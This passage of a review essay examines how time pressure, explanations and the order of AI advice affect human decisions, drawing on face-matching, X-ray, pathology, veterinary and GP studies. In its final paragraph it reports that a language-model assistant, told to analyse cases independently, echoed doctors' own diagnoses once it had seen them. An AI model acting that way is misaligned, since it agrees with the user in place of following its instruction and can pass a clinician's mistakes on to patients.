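If the aid is right 90% of the time, *s* is one half, and hurry lowers the accuracy of first answers from 88% to 78%, then final accuracy falls from 89% to 84%. The advice halves the loss, although people are no more willing to give way to it. A 5-point loss is harder to detect than a 10-point one, so the aided groups in Rieger and Manzey's second experiment may have had a smaller loss from hurry rather than no loss.

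This averaging should also help people who see the advice first, provided they sometimes follow it when they would otherwise have disagreed. Yet time pressure still reduced their performance. They may have concentrated on searching the image and given the earlier advice little weight. In the related luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, a coloured circle gave the advice for half a second before the X-ray appeared, and a coloured frame and a short label then repeated it beside the image. The advice "threat item" applied to the whole image, so people still had to search for where the item might be, whereas the alien explanation pointed to a particular symptom and could shorten the work.

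Finishing early was also less useful in that experiment, because participants had a fixed number of images, while the alien task let fast workers treat more patients. An experiment with a fixed number of cases can miss the main advantage of showing the advice first.

The luggage result would be more convincing if one experiment had randomly assigned people to the two orders. Different people took part in each experiment, so the difference in results could come from the samples as well as the order. Still, the result is a reason to show the advice second when viewing time is limited but people can answer at their own pace.

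### Hurrying the first look or the final decision

When people answer a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion, a deadline can shorten the time they have to reach their own answer or the time they have to weigh the suggestion before giving a final answer. Cao and colleagues varied these two times separately in spatial reasoning and counting tasks.

Shortening the first stage had different effects in different tasks and did not consistently make people rely more on the AI. Shortening the final stage usually made them rely on it less. This goes against the common rule of thumb that people rely more on AI when they are hurried.

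The rule makes more sense if it refers to whichever answer the person already has. In an advice-first design, that is the AI's recommendation, so someone who runs out of time is likely to enter it. In an advice-second design, the person has already formed her own answer when the advice arrives, so she is likely to keep it if she has only a moment to reconsider.

| What the deadline shortens | Answer already to hand | Likely effect on following the AI |
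| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole decision, advice-first | The AI's | More |
| The first look, advice-second | None yet | More if a weaker first answer makes people defer, otherwise little change |
| The final decision, advice-second | The person's own | Less |

The earlier drift-diffusion example gives the same prediction if the person's own answer gets the head start. Suppose her first answer is wrong and weighing the advice would gradually move her away from it. With the same numbers, she keeps the wrong answer 23% of the time when unhurried and 62% when hurried. Hurry strengthens anchoring as before, but she anchors on her own answer, so the result is underreliance on the advice.

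This stubbornness lowers accuracy when the aid is more accurate than people's first answers, and raises it when the aid is less accurate. Suppose people's first answers are right 75% of the time, and a short final stage cuts the share of disagreements in which they switch to the aid's answer from 60% to 30%. By the averaging formula, final accuracy with a 90% accurate aid falls from 84% to 79.5%. With a 60% accurate aid, it rises from 66% to 70.5%, because people keep more of their correct first answers.

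In an advice-second design, people can read the explanation only in the second stage. If an officer gets 12 seconds for her own judgement and 3 for the system's reply, she has time to see "same person" but hardly any to read why. If she then ignores the explanation, a better-written one is unlikely to help, but moving a few seconds from the first stage to the second might.

In the alien experiments, the time limits shortened both stages of the advice-second condition, and Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the stages separately. Overreliance in that group rose from 36% to 44%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The shorter first stage could have made people rely on the AI more while the shorter final stage made them rely on it less, leaving only a small change overall.

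### Access to a chatbot at the start or the end

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) studied a similar question over minutes instead of seconds. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer. The company would deal with water contamination it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, including a technical brochure, a newspaper article and a campaign pamphlet, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

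Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot study without a time limit, people had taken about 20 minutes on average. One group had no chatbot, one had it throughout, one had it only for the first third of the time, and one had it only for the last third. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, could answer questions about all seven documents.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of how trustworthy a source was. They lost a point for each invented fact, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded the essays. One of the researchers graded 100 participants' essays by hand and mostly agreed with its grades. After writing their essays, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory, for up to seven points.

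| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Gain from more time | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but people who began alone wrote better ones when they had 30. Unlike the alien experiments, this one directly tested whether the time available changed the effect of when people got the chatbot, and it clearly did (p < 0.001).

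The individual comparisons are weaker. With 10 minutes, both groups with access to the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than the group with late access, but not significantly higher than the group with no chatbot, so the experiment doesn't establish that early help was better than none. With 30 minutes, no two groups had significantly different essay scores. When the groups are combined, the two that had the chatbot from the start differ from the two that began alone by about 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. Zhi and colleagues do not report that test, but their statement that early access impaired essays when time was sufficient depends on combining the groups this way.

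Late access probably failed in the 10-minute version because people had too little time to use the chatbot. They had access for just over three minutes, during which they also had to finish writing. They added an average of only 0.68 arguments in that period, and 38% described making little or no use of the chatbot. The final stage in the experiment by Cao and colleagues was also short, leaving people little chance to use the advice.

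The reason early access was less helpful with 30 minutes is less clear. Zhi and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's first replies and explored less. People with access throughout looked at an average of 2.42 different documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for people with no chatbot, and remembered significantly fewer of the documents' main ideas. People with early access also lost the chatbot after 10 minutes and worked alone for the remaining 20, yet their essays were little better than those of people who had only 10 minutes in total.

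The researchers also counted "unique" arguments, which the chatbot had not given the participant. With the longer limit, these increased by 0.28 per essay for early access and 0.07 for continuous access, but by 1.80 for late access and 2.10 for no chatbot. This comparison exaggerates the difference because an argument that a participant thought of did not count as unique if the chatbot had also mentioned it, whereas every argument counted for people with no chatbot. People with continuous access for 30 minutes saw nearly seven valid arguments in the chatbot's replies.

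The chatbot offered more than a recommendation or an explanation. Many participants used it to summarise documents or check facts, and only some adopted its wording. An early summary can influence someone's thinking without recommending a decision, so these results can't be attributed to seeing the AI's answer first. There was also no correct decision to compare participants' decisions with, so there was no measure of overreliance.

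With enough time, people with late access balanced their arguments better than people without a chatbot, though both groups made about the same number of valid arguments (5.25 and 5.12). The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42 with late access and 4.41 without a chatbot, a significant difference. Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, 15 made their essays more balanced during the final third. Eight of these 15 had argued only against the offer until then, and added an average of about two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

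## Evidence on whether explanations are read and checked

Accuracy scores can show that an explanation didn't help, but not why. Suppose the passport system wrongly outputs "same person" and gives the ears a similarity score of 0.31, which is low and should raise doubts. Four officers let the traveller through. The first never looks at the explanation, and might need more time or a more prominent display. The second reads it but doesn't know whether 0.31 is high or low, so she needs plainer wording or training. The third knows the score is low but decides that ears don't matter much. The fourth notices only that the system measures ears and assumes it must be thorough, so she doesn't compare anything herself. A more impressive explanation could make her mistake more likely.

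These cases can overlap, because an explanation can reassure someone who has barely read it or hasn't understood it. Researchers have four main kinds of evidence for telling them apart:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response times | Whether people had time to read the explanation | What they did with the time |
| Mouse traces | Which parts of a display people uncovered | Whether they took in what they saw |
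| Eye tracking | Where people looked, and whether they went back and forth between the advice and the evidence | Whether they understood or used it |
| Self-reports | What people think they understood, trusted or found useful | What they actually did |

An experimenter can test whether people use an explanation by changing its content and seeing whether their decisions change. If officers accept the match as often with an ear score of 0.31 as with 0.95, they aren't using the score. If they also accept more matches with either score than with no explanation, the explanation is probably just reassuring them. A quiz would show whether they understood the score.

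### Time spent on explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants predicted whether university students would drop out. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the AI's explanation telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow the instruction. Participants spent less than 5 seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

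The 87% figure can't be taken as the share of explanations people leave unread. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read further. Some may have read the instruction and refused to enter an answer they knew was wrong. But participants had no deadline, so lack of time can't be the only reason people skip explanations.

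Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when people took less than 2 seconds over them, and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20. People probably spent longer on harder cases, so the difference doesn't show that reading the explanations was harmful.

Other studies suggest that people give explanations at least some attention. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people took about 6 or 7 seconds when they saw only the AI's label, and longer when the display also highlighted text or gave written reasons. But the added time can vary a lot between groups of participants. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that written explanations of charts raised the median time on a page from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds in a sample of 128 people, a difference that could be due to chance. In another sample of 63 people, they raised the median by at least 80% in every scenario.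 The researchers had decided in advance not to treat page time as a measure of mental effort, because the timer also ran while people entered ratings and people could switch browser tabs.

### Faster agreement and slower disagreement

Response times are more informative when researchers separate decisions that follow the AI from decisions that go against it. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 healthcare professionals whether to admit ten invented cancer patients with COVID-19. For the first five patients, a tool displayed a recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, it also displayed a chart comparing the patient's score with the scores and outcomes of earlier patients, and a chart showing which features had raised or lowered the score.

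| Median seconds per patient | Decision agreed with the tool | Decision went against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and score | 48 | 61 |
| Recommendation, score and explanation | 38 | 84 |

The 10-second decrease in time when people agreed was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the 23-second increase when they disagreed was not (p = 0.17). The charts may have reassured people who were inclined to agree and given people who had doubts more to examine.

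However, the explained cases always came last. By then participants had practised on five patients, and some may have been losing interest. Wysocki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes from overreliance on the explanation.

Practice alone should have made participants faster when they disagreed with the tool too, but one patient's case may have slowed them down. In each half of the experiment, the tool wrongly recommended sending one patient home. In the second half that patient was Christine, and 12 of the 23 participants overruled the tool. If participants overruled its correct recommendations equally often in both halves, about half of the disagreements in the second half were about her, so the 84 seconds may partly reflect how long her case took to assess.

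Faster agreement also did not clearly lead to more mistakes. When the tool gave wrong advice without an explanation, about a patient called Daniel, 15 participants followed it. When it gave wrong advice with an explanation, about another patient called Christine, 11 did. The difference is only four people and the patients were different, so this is weak evidence that the explanation helped.

The study had no time limit, but nine participants spent less than six minutes on all ten patients, an average of under 36 seconds each. Professionals can therefore make hurried decisions even in studies without a time limit.

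### Checking the original material

People can check an AI's answer without reading its explanation, by examining the image or data themselves. In their luggage experiment, Rieger and colleagues recorded how much of each X-ray participants examined. The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants then used the mouse to move a window about 6% the size of the image, which revealed the part beneath it.

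When there was no weapon, people uncovered less of the image with 5 seconds than with 10, and less with the aid than without it. One participant never uncovered any part of a weapon-free image when the aid was available. But the shorter time limit didn't significantly increase the aid's effect on how much people uncovered. When there was a weapon, people uncovered about as much of the image under either time limit, probably because they could stop once they found the weapon.

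*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) used a similar method with a highly reliable aid. Participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in the other. It made people worse at detecting targets when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. People searched less under time pressure, and they also searched less when they had the aid. The researchers take the latter as a sign that people followed the aid without checking thoroughly.

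Yet people with the aid always did worse than the aid alone, so they can't have accepted all of its answers. They also didn't search well enough to improve on its performance.

These mouse traces are good evidence that hurried people examine less of the material. But neither aid gave an explanation, so the traces can't show whether people would have skipped one. Moving a window with a mouse also takes more effort than moving one's eyes, so people may have searched less than they would in a normal image.

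*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the vehicle-assignment task in which participants had to pay to check the aid's advice with a calculator. When more money depended on the decision, they used the calculator more and rejected more of the aid's wrong advice. A more transparent display made them use the calculator less and decide faster, but didn't make them more accurate.

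The researchers count the reduction in checking as a benefit. That makes sense if people could see from the display whether the advice was right and so no longer needed the calculator. If the display had only reassured them, accuracy should have fallen, and the researchers report no fall. But average accuracy could also have changed little if the display helped people with some decisions and led them to accept bad advice on others.

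Telling people to check more carefully doesn't necessarily help. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a similar vehicle task in which higher transparency did improve accuracy. When participants trusted the aid too much or too little, some got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this didn't improve their accuracy. They may not have known what to look for, or may already have been checking as well as they could.

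### Where people look

Eye tracking can show whether people look at the explanation itself. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room. The physicians chose drug doses for a mannequin, saw an AI's recommendation with four explanations, and could then change the doses. Some of the recommendations were unsafe.

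The physicians looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation. They looked at an explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. The study was too small to tell whether this increase was real, so it doesn't show that physicians ignored the explanations when they most needed them. They looked at each of the four explanations more than one would expect from its size alone.

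Physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was had no clear relation to how much they looked at it. They gave their lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, to an explanation based on examples from the AI's training data, yet they looked at it more, relative to its size, than at any of the other three explanations. People may look at something for a long time because it is confusing.

Looking back and forth between the advice and the evidence is a better sign of checking. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for.

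When the AI was wrong, people who had the card moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds against 4.3). Han and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove understanding, since uncertainty could also make people look back and forth.

The study also recorded whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image closely or opened the card. Its published percentages give this breakdown of the cases where the AI was wrong:

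| What participants did | No card | Card available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Checked, then followed the AI | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Checked, then rejected its advice | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected its advice without a recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

People with the card checked more often, but opening the card counted as a check, which exaggerates the difference. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% without the card. The researchers don't treat this small gain as evidence of better diagnosis. Even after a recorded check, people with the card followed the AI in a third of cases. Some may have misread the X-ray, and others may have seen the problem and trusted the AI anyway.

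An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan and towards the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that people had less need to check the plan by eye. But the gaze data would look the same if people had skipped checks they should have made. The card in the X-ray study sent people back to the original image, which may be why it had the opposite effect.

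### Understanding takes time

People may read an explanation carefully and still need longer than a deadline allows. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested this with 34 ship navigators, who interpreted displays from an automated collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. Four levels of transparency varied how much the displays showed of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and input data.

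More transparency helped the navigators understand the situation better without increasing their mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. But when the display showed the reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. The researchers advise care with such displays when time is critical. The task required people to study the display, so the results show that professionals can understand this kind of explanation, but not that they would choose to read it during an emergency.

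Training probably matters too. In one version of the vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants a 25-minute presentation, 20 practice missions and another 20-minute presentation before the first test. People with that much preparation may need only seconds to understand a chart that would confuse a newcomer.

People can also find an explanation easy to read without learning when to distrust the AI. In the study by Wysocki and colleagues, 18 of the 23 professionals found the chart of contributing features easy to interpret. But 13 reported no change in their understanding of when and why the tool went wrong, and four said it got worse.

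### Trust without checking

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, text explanations seem to have reassured some people whether or not the AI was right. Among participants with no previous experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where it would correct their mistake and 73.3% of cases where it would replace their right answer with a wrong one. For experienced participants, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they were more sceptical and better at telling good advice from bad. These comparisons are exploratory and involve small subgroups.

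*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* similarly reports that explanations increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong, and didn't improve overall accuracy. The most persuasive explanations also made people respond much more slowly, so a slow response doesn't show that someone has found the flaws in an argument.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the helpful and harmful effects of explanations. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

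Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. When the researchers accounted for people's other ratings of the AI, those who rated it as more transparent switched less often from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But these people also tended to rate the AI as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave it higher ratings for either quality made that switch more often. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people accepted good corrections.

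This directly supports the idea that an explanation can aid judgement and encourage misplaced trust at the same time. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanation, not the trust or the sense of responsibility. People gave their ratings after making all their decisions, so someone who had often followed the AI might have called it competent to justify doing so. People can also feel that an AI is transparent without understanding it. And participants averaged about 68 seconds per car, with no deadline, so the experiment can't show which effect would be stronger when people are in a hurry.

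### What people skip under a deadline

Gaze studies without AI show how deadlines change what people look at and read. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), 26 people chose between a certain option and a risky one. With no time limit, their gaze rested on the certain option an average of 4.1 times and on the risky one 5.7 times. With a one-second limit, the averages fell to 2.7 and 2.3. People cut back most on the risky option, which was probably harder to evaluate. When using AI under time pressure, they might likewise cut back more on the explanation than on the simpler recommendation.

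In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), 39 people read texts with a limit of 30, 60 or 90 seconds. Cutting the limit from 90 to 30 seconds increased their reading speed by only 16%, from 166 to 192 words a minute. They also skipped more words, 39% compared with 31%, and went back to earlier words less often. Since they skipped many words even with 90 seconds, gaps in an eye-tracking record don't mean that someone hasn't read the text.

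None of these studies recorded whether people under a deadline looked at an AI's explanation. Researchers have observed hurried people searching less of an image, but with an aid that gave no explanation, and reading less, but with no AI involved. They have also observed people skipping explanations when they were not hurried. The claim that hurried people leave explanations unread is inferred from these results and from a few remarks by participants about following the AI when a timer was running.

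The inference is safer when the explanation takes longer to read. Someone with 10 seconds for the whole decision probably can't read all of a 50-word paragraph, but she could easily see a highlighted patch or a three-word reason. If she accepts a wrong answer despite one of these short explanations, she may have misunderstood it, ignored it or taken it as reassurance, and making it even shorter might not help.

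## Studies with clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers. Professionals may recognise bad advice sooner and need less time to check it, but they may be slower to change their minds.

Professionals also need time to make accurate decisions. *The PERFORM Study* compared AI language models with residents, doctors still training in a specialty, on cases in obstetrics and gynaecology. Residents' accuracy was 73.2% without a time limit and 49.6% with one, while the models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. Adopting every AI answer would have raised residents' accuracy by about 4 percentage points without the limit and 18 with it. But the residents worked without AI help, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted it.

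### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave specialists an AI's advice with and without a deadline. The team reanalysed the experiment in two later papers, so the three papers are not independent evidence.

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. For each of 20 tissue images, they estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate before some genetic tests, which can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants first judged every image without AI, then took a two-week break and judged the same images with an AI's estimate.

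In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. After 7.5 seconds, the tissue and the AI's output blurred, but people could still answer late. The researchers chose this limit because the fastest person in a pilot averaged 10 seconds per image, so most people probably had less time than they wanted.

The AI's estimate came with an explanation, which showed one cell the AI had classified as a typical tumour cell and one it had classified as a typical healthy cell. Participants could also switch on coloured dots marking each cell the AI had counted. A pathologist could use the dots to check whether the AI had misclassified other cells as tumour cells, but had only 7.5 seconds before the image blurred. Nobody saw the estimate without the explanation, so the study measured only their combined effect.

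| Average error in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The countdown added 1.7 points of error when people worked alone and 0.5 when they had the AI. This resembles the face-matching result, where advice offset some of the harm from time pressure, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Participants also always did the round with AI second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

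#### Right answers overturned

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI led people to abandon a correct judgement. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in the other 38.

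The AI reduced the average error, but the people who moved their estimates across the threshold for sequencing to agree with it were wrong more often than right. Both results are possible because moving an estimate from 60% to 50% can reduce the average error without changing whether the sample is judged suitable for sequencing, while a small move from 27% to 23% can change that decision.

The 38 cases are 7% of all estimates made with AI. That total includes cases where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so 7% isn't the rate at which pathologists gave in to bad advice. If the AI had contradicted a right answer 100 times, for example, the pathologists would have given in 38% of the time. Some of the 38 changes may also have been unrelated to the AI, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

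This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. But an experiment this size could have missed a rise from 7% to about 11%.

When participants abandoned a right answer, their new estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe, but each condition had only 19 such cases. The 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could be due to chance.

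#### More reliance or less consistent estimates?

The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance between a participant's first and second estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the second estimate and the AI's. A participant who moved from 30% to 40% after seeing the AI's estimate of 50% would score 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score rose significantly, from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

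The score is flawed because it counts moves away from the AI's advice as reliance on it. If the same pathologist had moved away from the AI, from 30% to 20%, she would still have scored 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. Time pressure probably makes people's estimates less consistent, which could raise the score even if they rely on the AI no more than before.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the score does not account for direction. They also modelled the final estimate as a weighted average of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the participant's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

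This is better evidence of reliance, but it has a related problem. A careful second look at the image should bring a pathologist closer to the truth, and so closer to a good AI's estimate, even if she ignores the AI. If time pressure also made her first estimate less accurate, the model would put less weight on that estimate and more on the AI's. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from the advice.

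#### Errors confirmed

The AI can also do harm by confirming a mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues call this false confirmation in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), and found it in 78 of the 560 estimates (14%). In these cases, the pathologist's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low by more than 5 points, and the first two were within 15 points of each other. By these definitions, the AI confirmed a mistake about twice as often as it overturned a right answer.

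The researchers expected time pressure to make people more susceptible to false confirmation, but the relationship they used to measure it became weaker. For every 10 points between the participant's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 6.5 points from the AI's without the countdown and 5.6 points with it.

But someone who relies more on the AI will end up closer to its estimate no matter how far away she started. The weaker relationship may therefore be the same increase in reliance, measured differently, which is close to Rosbach and colleagues' explanation. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16).

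An explanation could be especially valuable in cases of false confirmation, when the AI agrees with a pathologist's mistake. The recommendation gives her no reason to reconsider, but the coloured dots might show her that the AI has counted the wrong cells. However, people tend to spend less time on a decision when the AI agrees with them, and a deadline gives them even less reason to look at the dots.

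More experienced clinicians may rely less on AI, though the evidence conflicts. In the 2026 analysis, pathologists with more years of experience relied on the AI less. But in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a study of ten clinicians who saw AI predictions with explanations, the more experienced ones followed the AI more often. On average, the ten followed 86% of its predictions, including some wrong ones.

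### Veterinary radiologists and the order of advice

*Who Goes First?* tested the timing of AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a probability for each finding, with a red flag if it was at least 60%, but no reasons. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

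| | Advice-first | Advice-second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers matching the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Findings missed | 16% | 17% |
| False alarms when a finding was absent | 8% | 9% |

The high accuracy figures are misleading because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who reported no findings would have missed every problem and still been 93% accurate, more accurate than either group.

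The red flags give clearer evidence of anchoring. The AI's confidence was almost the same for findings just below and just above its 60% threshold, but it flagged only those above. The advice-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while the advice-second group reported 25% and 40%. The increase across the threshold was 13 percentage points larger when radiologists saw the flags from the start.

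This anchoring occurred mostly with less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that didn't need immediate care, the advice-first group reported it 76% of the time and the advice-second group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists worked harder on critical findings and paid less attention to the flags.

The advice-second group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI, whereas volunteers in the face-matching experiment accepted about half of the system's good corrections. The radiologists may have had more reason to trust themselves, but they also had to go back over a finished report covering 33 findings, which takes more effort than changing "same" to "different".

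Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, even though one had to judge first and review the advice afterwards. With so few radiologists, the study could have missed a difference of more than a minute. The radiologists had no deadline, so this result doesn't contradict the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people under time pressure were faster when they saw the advice first.

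Seeing the AI's advice first may also have prompted some useful doubt. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they asked for a colleague's opinion 11% of the time in the advice-first group and 6% in the advice-second group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These differences are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but the results suggest that seeing advice early doesn't always stop people from thinking for themselves.

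### How early suggestions can widen a diagnosis

Early advice can also make people consider more possibilities. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) describes a Greek replication of a British trial in which general practitioners got a list of possible diagnoses before they began asking questions.

In the British trial, 297 GPs diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. One group worked alone. The early group first saw a list averaging 17 possible diagnoses, based on the patient's complaint and medical record. The late group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of alternatives that their questions hadn't ruled out. GPs in this group could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

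The early group was right 69% of the time, the late group 65% and the group without suggestions 63%. Only the early list was significantly better than no list. Judging from the published odds ratios, the difference between early and late could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14), so the trial is better evidence that early suggestions help than that they work better than late ones. In Greece, Kostopoulou and colleagues again found that GPs made more accurate diagnoses with early suggestions.

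Doctors often think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds and choose their questions accordingly. Suppose a patient has chest pain caused by a blood clot in the lung, but the GP thinks only of a chest infection. She may ask about a cough and fever but not about recent surgery, which would make a clot more likely. If the list of possible diagnoses reminds her of clots before she starts, she can ask about surgery. If she sees it after settling on an infection, she has to reconsider that diagnosis.

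A simple formula shows how a list could help overall even if it were also distracting:

accuracy = chance of considering the right diagnosis × chance of choosing it once considered

Suppose a GP working alone considers the right diagnosis in 75% of cases and chooses it in 84% of those, so she is right 63% of the time. If a list of possible diagnoses leads her to consider the right one in 90% of cases, but the extra options mean she chooses it in only 77% of those, she is right 69% of the time.

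A single recommendation is more likely to narrow a clinician's thinking. If the screen displays only "chest infection", she has one possibility to confirm and no reminder of the others. The trial avoided this by listing many diagnoses in random order. The list always included the correct diagnosis, so the results don't show what happens when an AI leaves it out.

Neither trial had a deadline, and the British GPs had to keep the early list on the screen for at least 20 seconds. That is a small part of a ten-minute consultation, but it could be half of a passport officer's time with a traveller. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) reports a more realistic simulation, in which 34 GPs saw actors playing patients. Early suggestions improved accuracy without measurably lengthening consultations.

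### A language model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the order of advice, using a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The 70 participants were doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six written cases, with no time limit per case and instructions to put quality before quantity.

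In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered with the help of ordinary resources such as Google, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The AI gave evidence for and against its diagnoses and could produce a table comparing its analysis with the doctor's. All the doctors had access to these explanations, so the trial can't show whether the explanations added anything to the AI's list of diagnoses.

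| | Ordinary resources | AI second | AI first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

Both groups did significantly better with AI than doctors using only ordinary resources. However, the 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from another chance to think. The AI alone averaged 87%, so neither group showed complementarity.

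The overall difference between the two orders was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). They also took 57 seconds less per case, but this could be chance (p = 0.11). When the researchers excluded six doctors in the other group who hadn't followed the instructions, the time difference grew to a significant 92 seconds. That comparison is less reliable because doctors were excluded from only one group.

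Doctors who saw the AI's advice after answering changed their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI's comments on the doctors' reasoning may have made its advice harder to ignore, but the different task and more conversational tool could also explain the difference.

The order also changed the AI's advice. When Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first, but in only 3% where the AI went first. The doctor's answer sometimes influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. An ordinary classifier's answer does not depend on when a person sees it, but a chatbot that has read the doctor's answer may repeat her mistakes.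 Designers could avoid this by having the chatbot analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

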